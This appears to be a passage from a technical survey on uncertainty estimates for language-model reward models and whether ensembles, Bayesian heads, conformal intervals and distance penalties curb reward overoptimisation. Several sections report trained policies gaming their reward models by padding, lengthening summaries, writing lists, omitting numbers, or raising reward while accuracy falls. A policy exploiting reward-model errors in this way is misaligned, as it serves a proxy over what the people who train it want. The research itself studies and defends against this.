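| Method | Language model | Source of the spread | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | frozen | 20 small networks on the last layer | 32 billion weights |
| LoRA ensemble | adapted | 8 adapters, each with its own head | 4 billion |
| MC dropout with DPO | fine-tuned | 20 random masks before the last layer | 4 billion |
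| Bayesian linear head | frozen | Laplace approximation on the last layer | 32 billion |

Some of the reward models start from general Qwen3 language models, and others from Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Each method then trains on one of three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000), or the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000).

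The final test uses the benchmark from *RewardBench* by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024). Its 2,985 prompts cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer that humans have verified, such as correct code and code with a bug.

#### Confident and unconfident predictions

Each method assigns every answer an interval that extends k standard deviations on either side of its mean reward. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons where the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share where it is confident and wrong.

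This test is strict because it ignores the correlation between the two rewards. If k = 2, the standard deviations are equal and the correlation is 0.9, the gap between the means must exceed about nine standard deviations of the difference to count as confident. A comparison can therefore count as unconfident even when the model gives the order of the two rewards a probability close to 1.

*RewardUQ* ranks models by a score that rises with confident successes and falls with confident mistakes. If a model gets T comparisons right and F wrong, and is confident on CT of the right ones and CF of the wrong ones, the score is

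CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

Suppose two models each get 100 of 110 comparisons right. The first is confident on 40 of its correct answers and 2 of its mistakes, and scores 0.33. The second is confident on 70 correct answers and 5 mistakes, and scores 0.52. The second model suits a developer who wants to identify reliable labels. A cautious agent might prefer the first, because it is confident on only 2 of its 10 mistakes, while the second is confident on half of them.

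#### Errors in predictions and in bounds

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the predicted probabilities into bins, takes the gap between average prediction and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of comparisons:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |f_m − p_m|.

Here bin m holds n_m of the n comparisons, f_m is the fraction of those whose preference was predicted correctly, and p_m is their average predicted probability. Errors within a bin can cancel. If a model predicts 0.8 for every comparison in a bin, and the true probability is 0.6 for half of them and 1 for the rest, the bin adds nothing to the calibration error.

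*RewardUQ* adds a corresponding measure for the upper and lower bounds of the predicted probability. It penalizes an upper bound only where the bound's average in a bin is below the observed frequency. A model that always gave the range from 0 to 1 would therefore have no bound error. The ranking score offsets this weakness, since such a model would never be confident, but a low bound error alone is weak evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

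#### Results

No method did best in every setting. The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most of them but scored below the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when started from Skywork-Reward-V2, and worse than LoRA and dropout when started from general Qwen3 models. A possible explanation is that a general model's last layer lacks some of the distinctions that matter for rewards. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which used general models, could have done better with a different starting model.

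The success of the Bayesian linear head does not show that its standard deviations were the right size. Its intervals extended half a standard deviation on either side of the mean (k = 0.5), while those of the ensemble of heads and MC dropout extended two (k = 2). For a Gaussian, these intervals cover 38 and 95 per cent of the probability, respectively. A CVaR computed from the linear head's Gaussian would use the full standard deviation and could be far more pessimistic than the intervals in the benchmark.

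Calibration differed less between methods. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights trained on UltraFeedback, every method had an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. In the wider set of experiments, the bound error mostly stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-weight model. *RewardUQ* attributes this rise to overfitting.

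Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence in the larger ones. The detailed results show that confident mistakes became rarer with size, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. For example, if accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent while confident mistakes fell from 4 to 3 per cent of all predictions, their share of all mistakes would rise from 20 to 30 per cent. Most of the small models' predictions were close to 0.5, but their more certain ones were also slightly overconfident.

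*RewardUQ* leaves out tests of policy optimisation against these reward models because the many settings of a training run can hide differences between uncertainty estimates. Its results therefore help in choosing a starting model and an uncertainty method, but they do not establish that a penalty based on that method would prevent overoptimisation.

### A reward model that takes evidence in its prompt

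The methods in *RewardUQ* fix their uncertainty when training ends. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead put N labelled comparisons into the prompt as demonstrations of what some group of people prefers. The network outputs a utility u and a confidence s for each new answer. Together these define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, for the probability z that this group would prefer answer A to answer B:

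z ~ Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ), where μ = σ(u_A − u_B) and τ = 1 + log(1 + e^(s_A)) + log(1 + e^(s_B)).

The mean μ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a larger τ makes the distribution narrower. If the annotator chose A, the training loss is

−E[log z] + (c/N) · KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution),

where the constant c sets how strongly the loss pulls the distribution towards uniform. The pull weakens as the number of demonstrations grows.

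To test calibration, Hong and colleagues reversed the labels of some demonstrations and measured how often the model then ranked new pairs in the reversed order. They consider the model perfectly calibrated if reversing 30 per cent of the demonstrations makes it follow the reversed preference on 30 per cent of new pairs. On moral dilemmas, the average gap between the two percentages fell from 9.9 points with 8 demonstrations to 7.6 with 64, and was smaller than for a language model prompted to act as a judge.

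In a separate test on safety comparisons with 32 demonstrations, the gap was 26 points with an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, 25 with the Beta distribution but no regularisation towards uniform, and 10 with the full method. The Beta distribution evidently did little by itself, and most of the improvement came from the regularisation.

These results show that a reward model can respond gradually to mixed evidence, which a model with a fixed reward function cannot do, but they do not show that its probabilities are correct. If 70 per cent of the demonstrations support the reversed preference because 70 per cent of people hold it, a calibrated model would give that preference a probability of 0.7 on every similar pair. It would therefore always rank the answer favoured by that preference first, and the test would record a gap of 30 points. Across the 11 proportions tested, a model that always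 followed the majority of its demonstrations would have an average gap of 18 points, however accurate its probabilities were.

The width of the Beta distribution matters more for a cautious agent, and the test does not examine it. The loss does not reward a width that tracks missing knowledge. If a fraction p of annotators would choose A, the distribution that minimises the average loss is

Beta(1 + pN/c, 1 + (1 − p)N/c), so τ = 2 + N/c.

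Hong and colleagues prove this for a single observed choice, where p = 1. The best τ is the same for every pair, whether the demonstrations concern closely related or unrelated questions. With 8 demonstrations and c = 0.1, the value in their main experiments, the best τ is 82, and an evenly split pair has a standard deviation of 0.055. A trained network may not reach this optimum, so its τ can vary in practice, but the loss does not favor a wider distribution on unfamiliar pairs. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) identified the same weakness in other losses that train a network to output a distribution over probabilities.

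### Averages over familiar data

Language reward models can look well calibrated on a benchmark. The best model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.2 per cent on RewardBench, against 26.7 per cent for the baseline. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE below 3 per cent on another benchmark, after fitting two constants on half of the data and testing on the other half. That procedure corrects the overall scale of the predictions for one kind of data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) likewise uses a held-out fifth of the training set to calibrate the reward intervals it uses in training.

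A reward model can be accurate on familiar data and still make large errors on other data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examines process reward models, which estimate the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. One can check such an estimate by finishing the solution many times and counting how often the answer is correct. The reward models overestimated the probability of success, and the error was larger on harder problems and when a weaker language model wrote the solutions.

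Ordinary reward models also do worse on new prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly unseen human prompts, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the format, since a model must now pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two.

Even on the right kind of data, an average can hide large errors in a few important cases. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated on 99 per cent of comparisons, but on the remaining 1 per cent it is 95 per cent sure and right only 45 per cent of the time. These cases add at most 0.005 to the ECE, because the measure weights each bin by its size. For a policy that favours such cases, the reward model would be much less reliable than the benchmark suggests.

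### Labels are not rewards

Testing the lower tail of a posterior directly requires the true rewards of many answers. If the posterior is calibrated, about 5 per cent of those rewards should fall below the 5th percentile it gives for each answer. But researchers observe only people's choices between answers, not the true rewards.

When each pair is labelled only once, the labels test only the mean of a model's distribution over preference probabilities. Suppose one model gives A a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, with no epistemic uncertainty. Another assigns a 75 per cent chance to the preference probability being 0.9 and a 25 per cent chance to its being 0.1. Both predict that 70 per cent of labels will favour A, so they have the same calibration error, although only the second model's uncertainty gives a cautious agent a reason to hesitate. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic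 Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) attributes the general difficulty to the fact that each label records one choice, whereas a fair test of a distribution over probabilities would require observations of probabilities.

Even two independent labels per pair help distinguish the two models. In the example, both labels should favour A in 49 per cent of cases if the certain model is right, and in 61 per cent if the uncertain one is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) averages several annotations to estimate each pair's preference probability. A precise estimate takes many labels, since an average of ten still has a standard error of 0.16 when opinion is evenly split.

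Hahami and colleagues object that Bradley–Terry training gives the same label to a 51 per cent preference and a 99 per cent preference. This objection is strongest when developers store only the majority's choice. If they keep the individual votes, training with the usual loss can recover both percentages, given enough data.

Collecting more annotations does not reveal errors that the annotators share. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that, without outside evidence about quality, disagreement within an ensemble cannot identify an error common to all its members. For example, if every member overrates long answers by two points, their scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better.

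A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for the truth, because its random errors look like an error shared by all ensemble members. Afrin and Shihab propose using two measures of quality with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate language model. Their correction recovers the ensemble's true error covariance only if the two measures' errors are independent. Independence is easier to arrange for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than for advice or summaries.

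### Counting rare failures

Suppose a developer does have reliable labels and wants to check a claimed failure rate of 1 per cent to within half a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence. The standard formula for the number of independent labels gives

n = 1.96² · 0.01 · 0.99 / 0.005² ≈ 1,521.

Every category of RewardBench is smaller than this. The largest, reasoning, has 1,431 comparisons. Ordinary chat has 358, which gives a margin of error of about one percentage point, as large as the failure rate. To measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent to within 0.05 points, the developer would need about 15,400 labels.

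Many benchmark items are not independent either. Of the 1,431 reasoning comparisons, 984 come from 164 programming problems, each written in six languages. If failures on versions of the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, those 984 comparisons would provide as much information as about 281 independent ones.

The labels must also come from the population to which the claim applies. To estimate how often a reward model is wrong when it is confident, the developer needs about 1,500 labels on confident predictions alone. If only a quarter of predictions are confident, the developer must score about 6,000 comparisons to find that many. A sample of ordinary answers can't be used to estimate the failure rate for answers that a policy selects, because the policy's answers change as it trains.

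## Whether uncertainty estimates hold up when a policy optimises against them

The fourth premise is that an uncertainty estimate stays useful while a policy searches for answers with a high mean score and low reported uncertainty. Experiments on language models only partly support this.

### What a search selects

Suppose each answer's score is its true reward plus an independent error. An answer with a very high score then probably has both a high reward and a large positive error. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, calculate the effect for a linear reward model with Gaussian features. Best-of-n achieves a fixed fraction of the gain in true reward that a perfect reward model would achieve:

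1 / √(1 + v_e / v_r),

where v_e is the variance of the error and v_r the variance of the true reward. If the two are equal, the fraction is 71 per cent, whether n is 2 or 10,000. A larger search wastes part of its effort on errors but still improves the answers. For true quality to fall, something else has to go wrong. The worst answers may be the most overrated, for instance, or the errors may have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

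Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of the gain from choosing a reward model's top-scoring summary remains when other reward models score it. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For models with 3 billion weights, the best of 64 summaries scored 2.21 points higher than a random one on the reward model used to select it. The gain was 89 per cent as large on reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 76 per cent as large on those from other pretrained networks. The second figure was the same for every number of summaries from 2 to 64, as one would expect with Gaussian errors. It probably still overstates the real gain, because all the models may share some errors.

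Penalising uncertainty changes which errors the search selects. Suppose 5 per cent of a policy's answers are badly overrated, and an ensemble disagrees strongly about 98 per cent of these. The ensemble's spread would look excellent when tested on random answers, because only 1 in 1,000 would be overrated without strong disagreement. Suppose also that an overrated answer always scores higher than a sound one, unless a penalty for disagreement removes it. The probability of choosing an overrated answer is then:

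| n | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 96% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 12,500 | 100% | 100% |

Here the penalty lets the developer search about fifty times as many answers at the same risk. But it only delays the failure, and the test on random answers would not show when it would happen.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from the reference model than best-of-n can. Best-of-n raises the probability of any answer by a factor of at most n. If the reference model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, best-of-12,500 will return it less than once in 80,000 runs. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty can learn to give that answer every time. An uncertainty estimate that works in best-of-n may therefore fail in reinforcement learning.

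### Five reward models and a gold standard

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles against a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for true human preference. Their gold model, which had 7 billion parameters, compared pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The answers came from the 1.4-billion-parameter policy that they later optimised. In one version of the data, they flipped 25 per cent of the gold model's preference labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

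They then trained five small reward models on the same labels, most often with 44 million weights each. The members started from one pretrained model and differed only in the random initialisation of the output head and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. (Hahami and colleagues derive rules of this sort from a single formula.)

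In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising variance across its members led to no overoptimisation. Using the mean reward led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single reward model, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. Most of the benefit came from the first four ensemble members, and a fifth added little.

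The results were weaker in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the minimum reward across models or penalising the variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 0.2 to stop overoptimisation, and the final policy was significantly worse. The ensemble methods and the KL penalty therefore worked better together than separately.

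Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between members rose about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20 per cent under the variance penalty. Maximising the mean therefore moved the policy towards answers on which the members disagreed, and the penalty kept it away from them. Low variance alone does not show that the answers produced under the penalty were good. The evidence for that is the gold score, which a developer working with real preferences does not have.

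Coste and colleagues explain that using the ensemble's minimum score prevents overoptimisation under a similar condition, that at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. If the five members overrate an answer by 2, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 points, their minimum score still overrates it by 2.

### Separately pretrained members and human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues used their 25 reward models to compare two types of five-member ensemble. A pretrain ensemble has one member from each of the five pretrained networks. The members of a finetune ensemble share a pretrained network and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, much like those of Coste and colleagues. People labelled the summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers evaluated the results mainly with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

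In best-of-64 selection on the Reddit summaries, using reward models with 3 billion parameters, the selected summary beat one from the original policy in 90.0 per cent of cases for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3 per cent for the finetune ensemble and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores. Using the minimum instead lowered the pretrain ensemble's win rate to 88.3 per cent. With the smallest members, of 220 million parameters, the minimum did slightly better than the mean on this task, at 72.7 per cent against 72.1.

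The differences were again larger with reinforcement learning. The following table gives the judge's average score for helpful dialogue after training with the smallest reward models. A lower λ means a weaker KL penalty.

| λ | Single model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Finetune ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
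| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At λ = 0.025 every policy had become worse according to the judge, although each earned more of its own reward. The pretrain ensemble lost the least. Subtracting the standard deviation helped the finetune ensemble a little but made the pretrain ensemble worse, so the diversity of the members mattered more than the rule for combining them. The subtraction may have hurt because it favours answers on which the members agree, and more of those answers may be shared mistakes when the KL penalty is weak. Larger members were safer, and when each had 3 billion weights, optimising the mean of the pretrain ensemble still improved the policy at λ = 0.01, the weakest penalty in the experiment.

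Even these results may be too optimistic. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison for the largest reward models with a second judge, a prompted language model that was not trained on the preference data. Ensembles again did better than single models, but this judge's ratings showed more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning than the first judge's. A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models tends to share some of their errors, so it overrates answers that exploit them.

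The policies also changed in ways that no one had asked for:

- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 per cent. It was about 8 per cent in the preference data, for chosen and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. Annotators had shown only a slight preference for length and copying.
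- On a third task, which rewarded news summaries for factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that asserts less has fewer chances to be wrong.

The ensemble prevented none of these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to errors that the members share. The evidence is clear for length and missing numbers, because policies trained on each member separately changed in the same direction. It is less uniform for lists, where the rise to about 50 per cent occurred for the ensemble but for only three of its five members. The experiment used the mean of the members' rewards, and using the minimum might have given the other two more influence.

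### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles can effectively counter overoptimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues that they reduce it without eliminating it. These conclusions differ partly because of the labels. Random label flips are unrelated to an answer's content. If the gold model always prefers A to B and a quarter of the labels are flipped, 75 per cent still favour A, so the flips shrink the gaps between rewards but preserve their order. With limited data, small networks may fit the flipped labels in different ways, and a conservative rule can respond to the resulting disagreement between ensemble members. A preference for long answers that most annotators share would mislead all the members in the same direction.

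The gold model also removes part of the problem by definition. If it gives lists higher scores, a policy that writes more lists counts as better. With human preferences, people may not want more lists, and a reward model trained on the same labels cannot determine whether they do.

Whether uncertainty estimates hold up also depends on which model wrote the reward models' training answers. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on answers from the policy itself, so the policy's early outputs resembled the training data. In the dialogue task of Eisenstein and colleagues, a different language model with 52 billion parameters wrote the training answers, so the reward models had to extrapolate from the start of optimisation.

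The two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles did better than single reward models, reinforcement learning caused more problems than best-of-n, and conservative rules helped somewhat when the ensemble members were small. But a developer who trains on human labels is closer to the setting of Eisenstein and colleagues, where conservative rules helped little and ensemble members still shared errors.

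### Errors shared by all members

A simple model shows how much an ensemble can achieve. Let each member's error be the sum of a shared part with variance s² and a separate part with variance e². The average of K members then has error variance

s² + e²/K,

while the variance between the members estimates e² only. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and s² and e² are both 0.5. By the formula of Yu and colleagues, best-of-n with one reward model achieves 71 per cent of the possible gain. An ensemble of five achieves 79 per cent, and an infinite ensemble 82 per cent. If s² were 5 instead of 0.5, the members would disagree exactly as much as before, but even the infinite ensemble would achieve only 41 per cent.

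*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best achievable value as models are added. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. The paper acknowledges that models fine-tuned from the same base model may not meet the zero-average condition.

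Using different language models does not guarantee that condition either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with four models from different developers as evaluators. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when assessing a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but the policy still learned to exploit it.

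This is only a partial test of caution, because the average does not penalise disagreement between evaluators. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained, so training could change its verdicts as well as its answers. Still, the other three were frozen and came from separate pretraining runs, and averaging in their scores did not prevent the failure.

### Laplace uncertainty in best-of-n

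An approximate posterior around a single reward model could in principle detect uncertainty that a small ensemble of fine-tuned models misses. Yang and colleagues tested their Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters in nearly the same setup as Coste and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion weights, a policy of 1.4 billion and reward models of 70 million. They drew 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts.

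With one ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n grew. The Laplace penalty gave considerably better results whether it used the standard deviation or the variance, though the variance may have done slightly better when n was small. The penalty also grew with n, as expected if the search was reaching answers that the reward model's training data covered less well.

An ensemble of ordinary reward models also did much better than a single one, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. The combined penalty ignores disagreement between the members' mean scores, so this improvement suggests that the Laplace variance contained information that averaging the members had not used.

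The evidence has the same limits as the best-of-n results of Coste and colleagues, because the labels came from a gold model and the training answers came from the policy. Yang and colleagues state in their conclusion that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n. In their example of reinforcement learning without a penalty, an overoptimised policy was asked for a company that gives back to its community and repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The answer scored 7.1 under the learned reward model and −0.9 under the gold model.

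### Prediction intervals in group-based training

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes UARM, which needs neither an ensemble nor a posterior. It is designed for GRPO, a training algorithm that draws a group of answers to each prompt and gives an answer with reward r_i the advantage (r_i − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. One badly overrated answer can distort the advantages of the whole group, because it raises both μ and σ.

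UARM works in four steps.

1. Train the reward model to predict several quantiles of an answer's human rating. The median serves as the reward.
2. On held-out answers, find how many neighbouring quantile bands an interval must include to contain 90 per cent of the actual ratings. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that adjust intervals on held-out data to reach a chosen coverage.
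3. For each new answer, convert the width of its interval into a noise level n_i.
4. Replace the advantage by

[s² / (s² + n_i²)] · (r_i − μ)/s,

where s² is the group's variance minus the average noise variance.

The paper gives an example with four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the group mean is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives these two answers advantages of −0.15 and +1.66, so the policy would learn to pad. If the noise level is 12 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three, the advantages become −0.33 for the concise answer and +0.19 for the padded one. The formula nearly removes the incentive to pad, but it discourages the concise answer more than before, because the group mean still includes the padded answer's full score of 20. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores would address this.

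The intervals also come with a guarantee, which applies when the new answers are exchangeable with the held-out ones, as if both came from the same random sample. A policy that optimises the reward breaks this condition. Selecting answers by reward can make the intervals unreliable even before the policy changes. If 10 per cent of ratings fall outside their intervals, half of them below, then 5 per cent of answers are rated below their intervals. A group of 64 independent answers has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one such answer, and a search for high rewards tends to pick them.

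On held-out data, UARM identified reliable predictions better than the ensembles and dropout methods it was compared with. When each method was scored on the half of the answers with its lowest uncertainty estimates, UARM's reward explained 54 per cent of the variance in helpfulness ratings on one dataset, compared with 40 per cent for a deep ensemble and 37 per cent for MC dropout. The abstract also claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments measure only prediction on held-out answers, and the paper leaves broader tests of online training to future work. UARM's intervals also include disagreement among raters, so a wide interval doesn't necessarily mean that the reward model lacks data.

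### Distance from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between ensemble members works well as an uncertainty estimate near the boundary between good and bad answers, but misses some errors because a policy can move far from the training data to a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect MC dropout to have the same weakness, and recommend methods that explicitly represent an answer's distance from the preference data. Such a method can flag an unfamiliar answer even when every ensemble member gives it a high reward.

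#### Distance in the reward model's features

Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvPO, measure distance in the last layer of one reward model. If e is the embedding of an answer there, its uncertainty is

U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e), with M = cI + Σ e_j e_jᵀ,

where the sum runs over all the training answers and b and c are constants. Suppose c = 1 and 1,000 training embeddings of length 1 all point in the same direction. A new answer in that direction has an uncertainty of 0.03b, and one of the same length at right angles to it has an uncertainty of b. Since M⁻¹ can be computed in advance, the method adds little work for each answer.

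They tested this measure during PPO, with a gold model of 13 billion weights and a policy and reward model of 7 billion each. As training went on, U rose with the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward. They also tested an ensemble of roughly comparable total size, made up of three 3-billion-weight reward models, and its spread followed the gap less closely. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble's spread did not rise steadily with the gap, even with five models.

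In a separate test with human preferences, they subtracted each uncertainty estimate from the reward in the same way, answer by answer. On the summaries, the policy trained with U won 64 per cent of comparisons against the one trained with the ensemble and lost 26 per cent. On general dialogue, it won 39.5 per cent and lost 31 per cent. However, the policy trained with U also learned from a larger reward model, so its advantage may come from better mean scores as much as from better uncertainty estimates.

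Apart from the constant b, the formula for U is the posterior standard deviation in a Bayesian linear regression on the embeddings. The measure is close to a Laplace approximation on the last layer, so the experiment mainly compares two approximate posteriors and does not show that distance measures outperform posteriors.

#### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues use a penalty, which they call caution, that is even further from a posterior. They train a small network to predict the internal features that a frozen reward model computes for typical answers. The network should predict well on answers like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones. Its squared prediction error serves as the uncertainty estimate, and best-of-n picks the answer with the highest reward minus a multiple of this error.

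They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained the predictor on that model's answers to GSM8K problems. They also applied the predictor, without retraining, to the harder maths problems of MATH-500 and to BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The accuracies at N = 512 were as follows.

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
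| Reward only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3 per cent for a smaller N, then fell to 71.5 per cent. The penalty prevented most of that fall. In one example, the reward model ranked a long but wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

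The last row of the table shows the results of choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward. This did almost as well as combining the two on GSM8K and clearly better on the other two benchmarks. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model was so misleading that giving it any weight lowered accuracy. The penalty evidently did more than correct uncertain rewards, since it selected good answers without them.

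Formatting explains part of the result. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and many answers that the reward model scored highly did not use it. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the correct result, and that the penalty helps by filtering out those in the wrong format. This is useful on a benchmark that checks the final answer automatically, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty would detect bad advice in a fluent, well-formatted reply.

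The predictor also learned which answers are typical of the policy, and these may differ from the answers that resemble the reward model's training data. It was trained on none of the comparisons used to train the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a low prediction error means that an answer resembles a solution to a school maths problem, but it is not evidence that the reward model can score the task accurately. In this respect the penalty works more like a KL penalty than like a posterior over rewards.

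Two further experiments varied the target and the size of the predictor. When the target was a random network instead of the reward model's features, the best accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 for the original method. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately than small ones but gave slightly worse results, apparently because they also generalised to unusual answers, which made those answers harder to detect. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor by minimising its error alone.

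Yu and colleagues also prove that the penalty outperforms ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right in the directions covered by the training data and wrong only in the others. Under that assumption, distance detects every error. The assumption fails when annotators introduce errors, such as a preference for length, into the training data itself.

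#### When distance and disagreement conflict

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different strengths of pull towards the reference model. A stronger pull brought the policy's answers closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but it also raised the uncertainty estimated by an ensemble of reward models. Both trends held at every strength tested. The paper suggests that policies trained with a stronger pull gave less varied answers, concentrated in a region where the ensemble's members disagreed.

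A penalty on distance would have favoured exactly those policies. However, the paper measured distance crudely, as the angle between an answer's embedding and the average training embedding. If half of the training embeddings point north and half point east, their average points north-east, where there may be no training answers. Zhang and colleagues' formula accounts for the spread of the data in each direction, so it is less vulnerable to this problem. The result is therefore better evidence against penalising distance from an average than against distance penalties in general.

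Distance seems worth adding to an ensemble, but the experiments do not show that it works better than one. None of them compares it with an ensemble of separately pretrained reward models of the same size, and Yu and colleagues did not test their penalty against any ensemble. The two methods also miss different errors. Distance could have flagged the Reddit summaries that grew to twice their usual length, even though every member of the ensemble scored them highly. Disagreement between members can reveal that familiar answers are hard to judge, which distance cannot.

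The lists in the dialogue experiment might have escaped both. About 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data were lists, so with roughly 22,000 training pairs the reward models were trained on thousands of them. A single list was therefore not unusual. Only the frequency was new, since half of the policy's answers were lists. A developer could detect that change by comparing the policy's answers as a group with the training answers, but would still have to ask people whether they prefer the lists.

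## When tail objectives magnify errors in the posterior

A cautious agent can choose badly even if the approximation is close to the posterior and stays close while a policy searches for high scores. A tail objective depends on a small part of the distribution, and the approximation's errors may lie mostly in that part. The fifth premise is that a tail measure of the approximation is close to the same measure of the posterior. Whether this holds depends on the kind of error. A standard deviation that is slightly too small has little effect on CVaR, even at very low α, but a missing bad case can change CVaR by any amount.

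### How far CVaR can move

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For rewards, which are single numbers, the best plan matches the distributions quantile by quantile. If q_P(u) is the reward below which a fraction u of the distribution P lies, then

W(P, Q) = ∫₀¹ |q_P(u) − q_Q(u)| du.

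CVaR averages the same quantiles over the lowest α:

CVaR_α(P) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_P(u) du.

Subtracting the CVaR of Q from that of P gives

|CVaR_α(P) − CVaR_α(Q)| ≤ (1/α) ∫₀^α |q_P(u) − q_Q(u)| du ≤ W(P, Q)/α.

The last step holds because raising the integral's upper limit from α to 1 cannot decrease it. Prashanth and Bhat reach the same bound from the definition of CVaR as a maximum over s. For any s, the term max(0, s − x) changes by no more than x does, so its average differs between the two distributions by at most their Wasserstein distance.

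The constant 1/α cannot be made smaller. Suppose the exact posterior gives an answer a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −19 with probability 0.05, while the approximation gives it a reward of 1 for certain. The distance between the two distributions is 1, because 5 per cent of the probability has to move 20 points. The mean rewards also differ by 1, but the CVaRs at α = 0.05 are −19 and 1, a difference of 20, which is 1/α times the distance.

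The bound limits how much a cautious agent can lose. Let C(a) be the CVaR of answer a under the exact posterior and Ĉ(a) its CVaR under the approximation, and suppose they differ by at most ε for every answer. If a* has the highest C and the agent picks â, which has the highest Ĉ, then

C(a*) ≤ Ĉ(a*) + ε ≤ Ĉ(â) + ε ≤ C(â) + 2ε.

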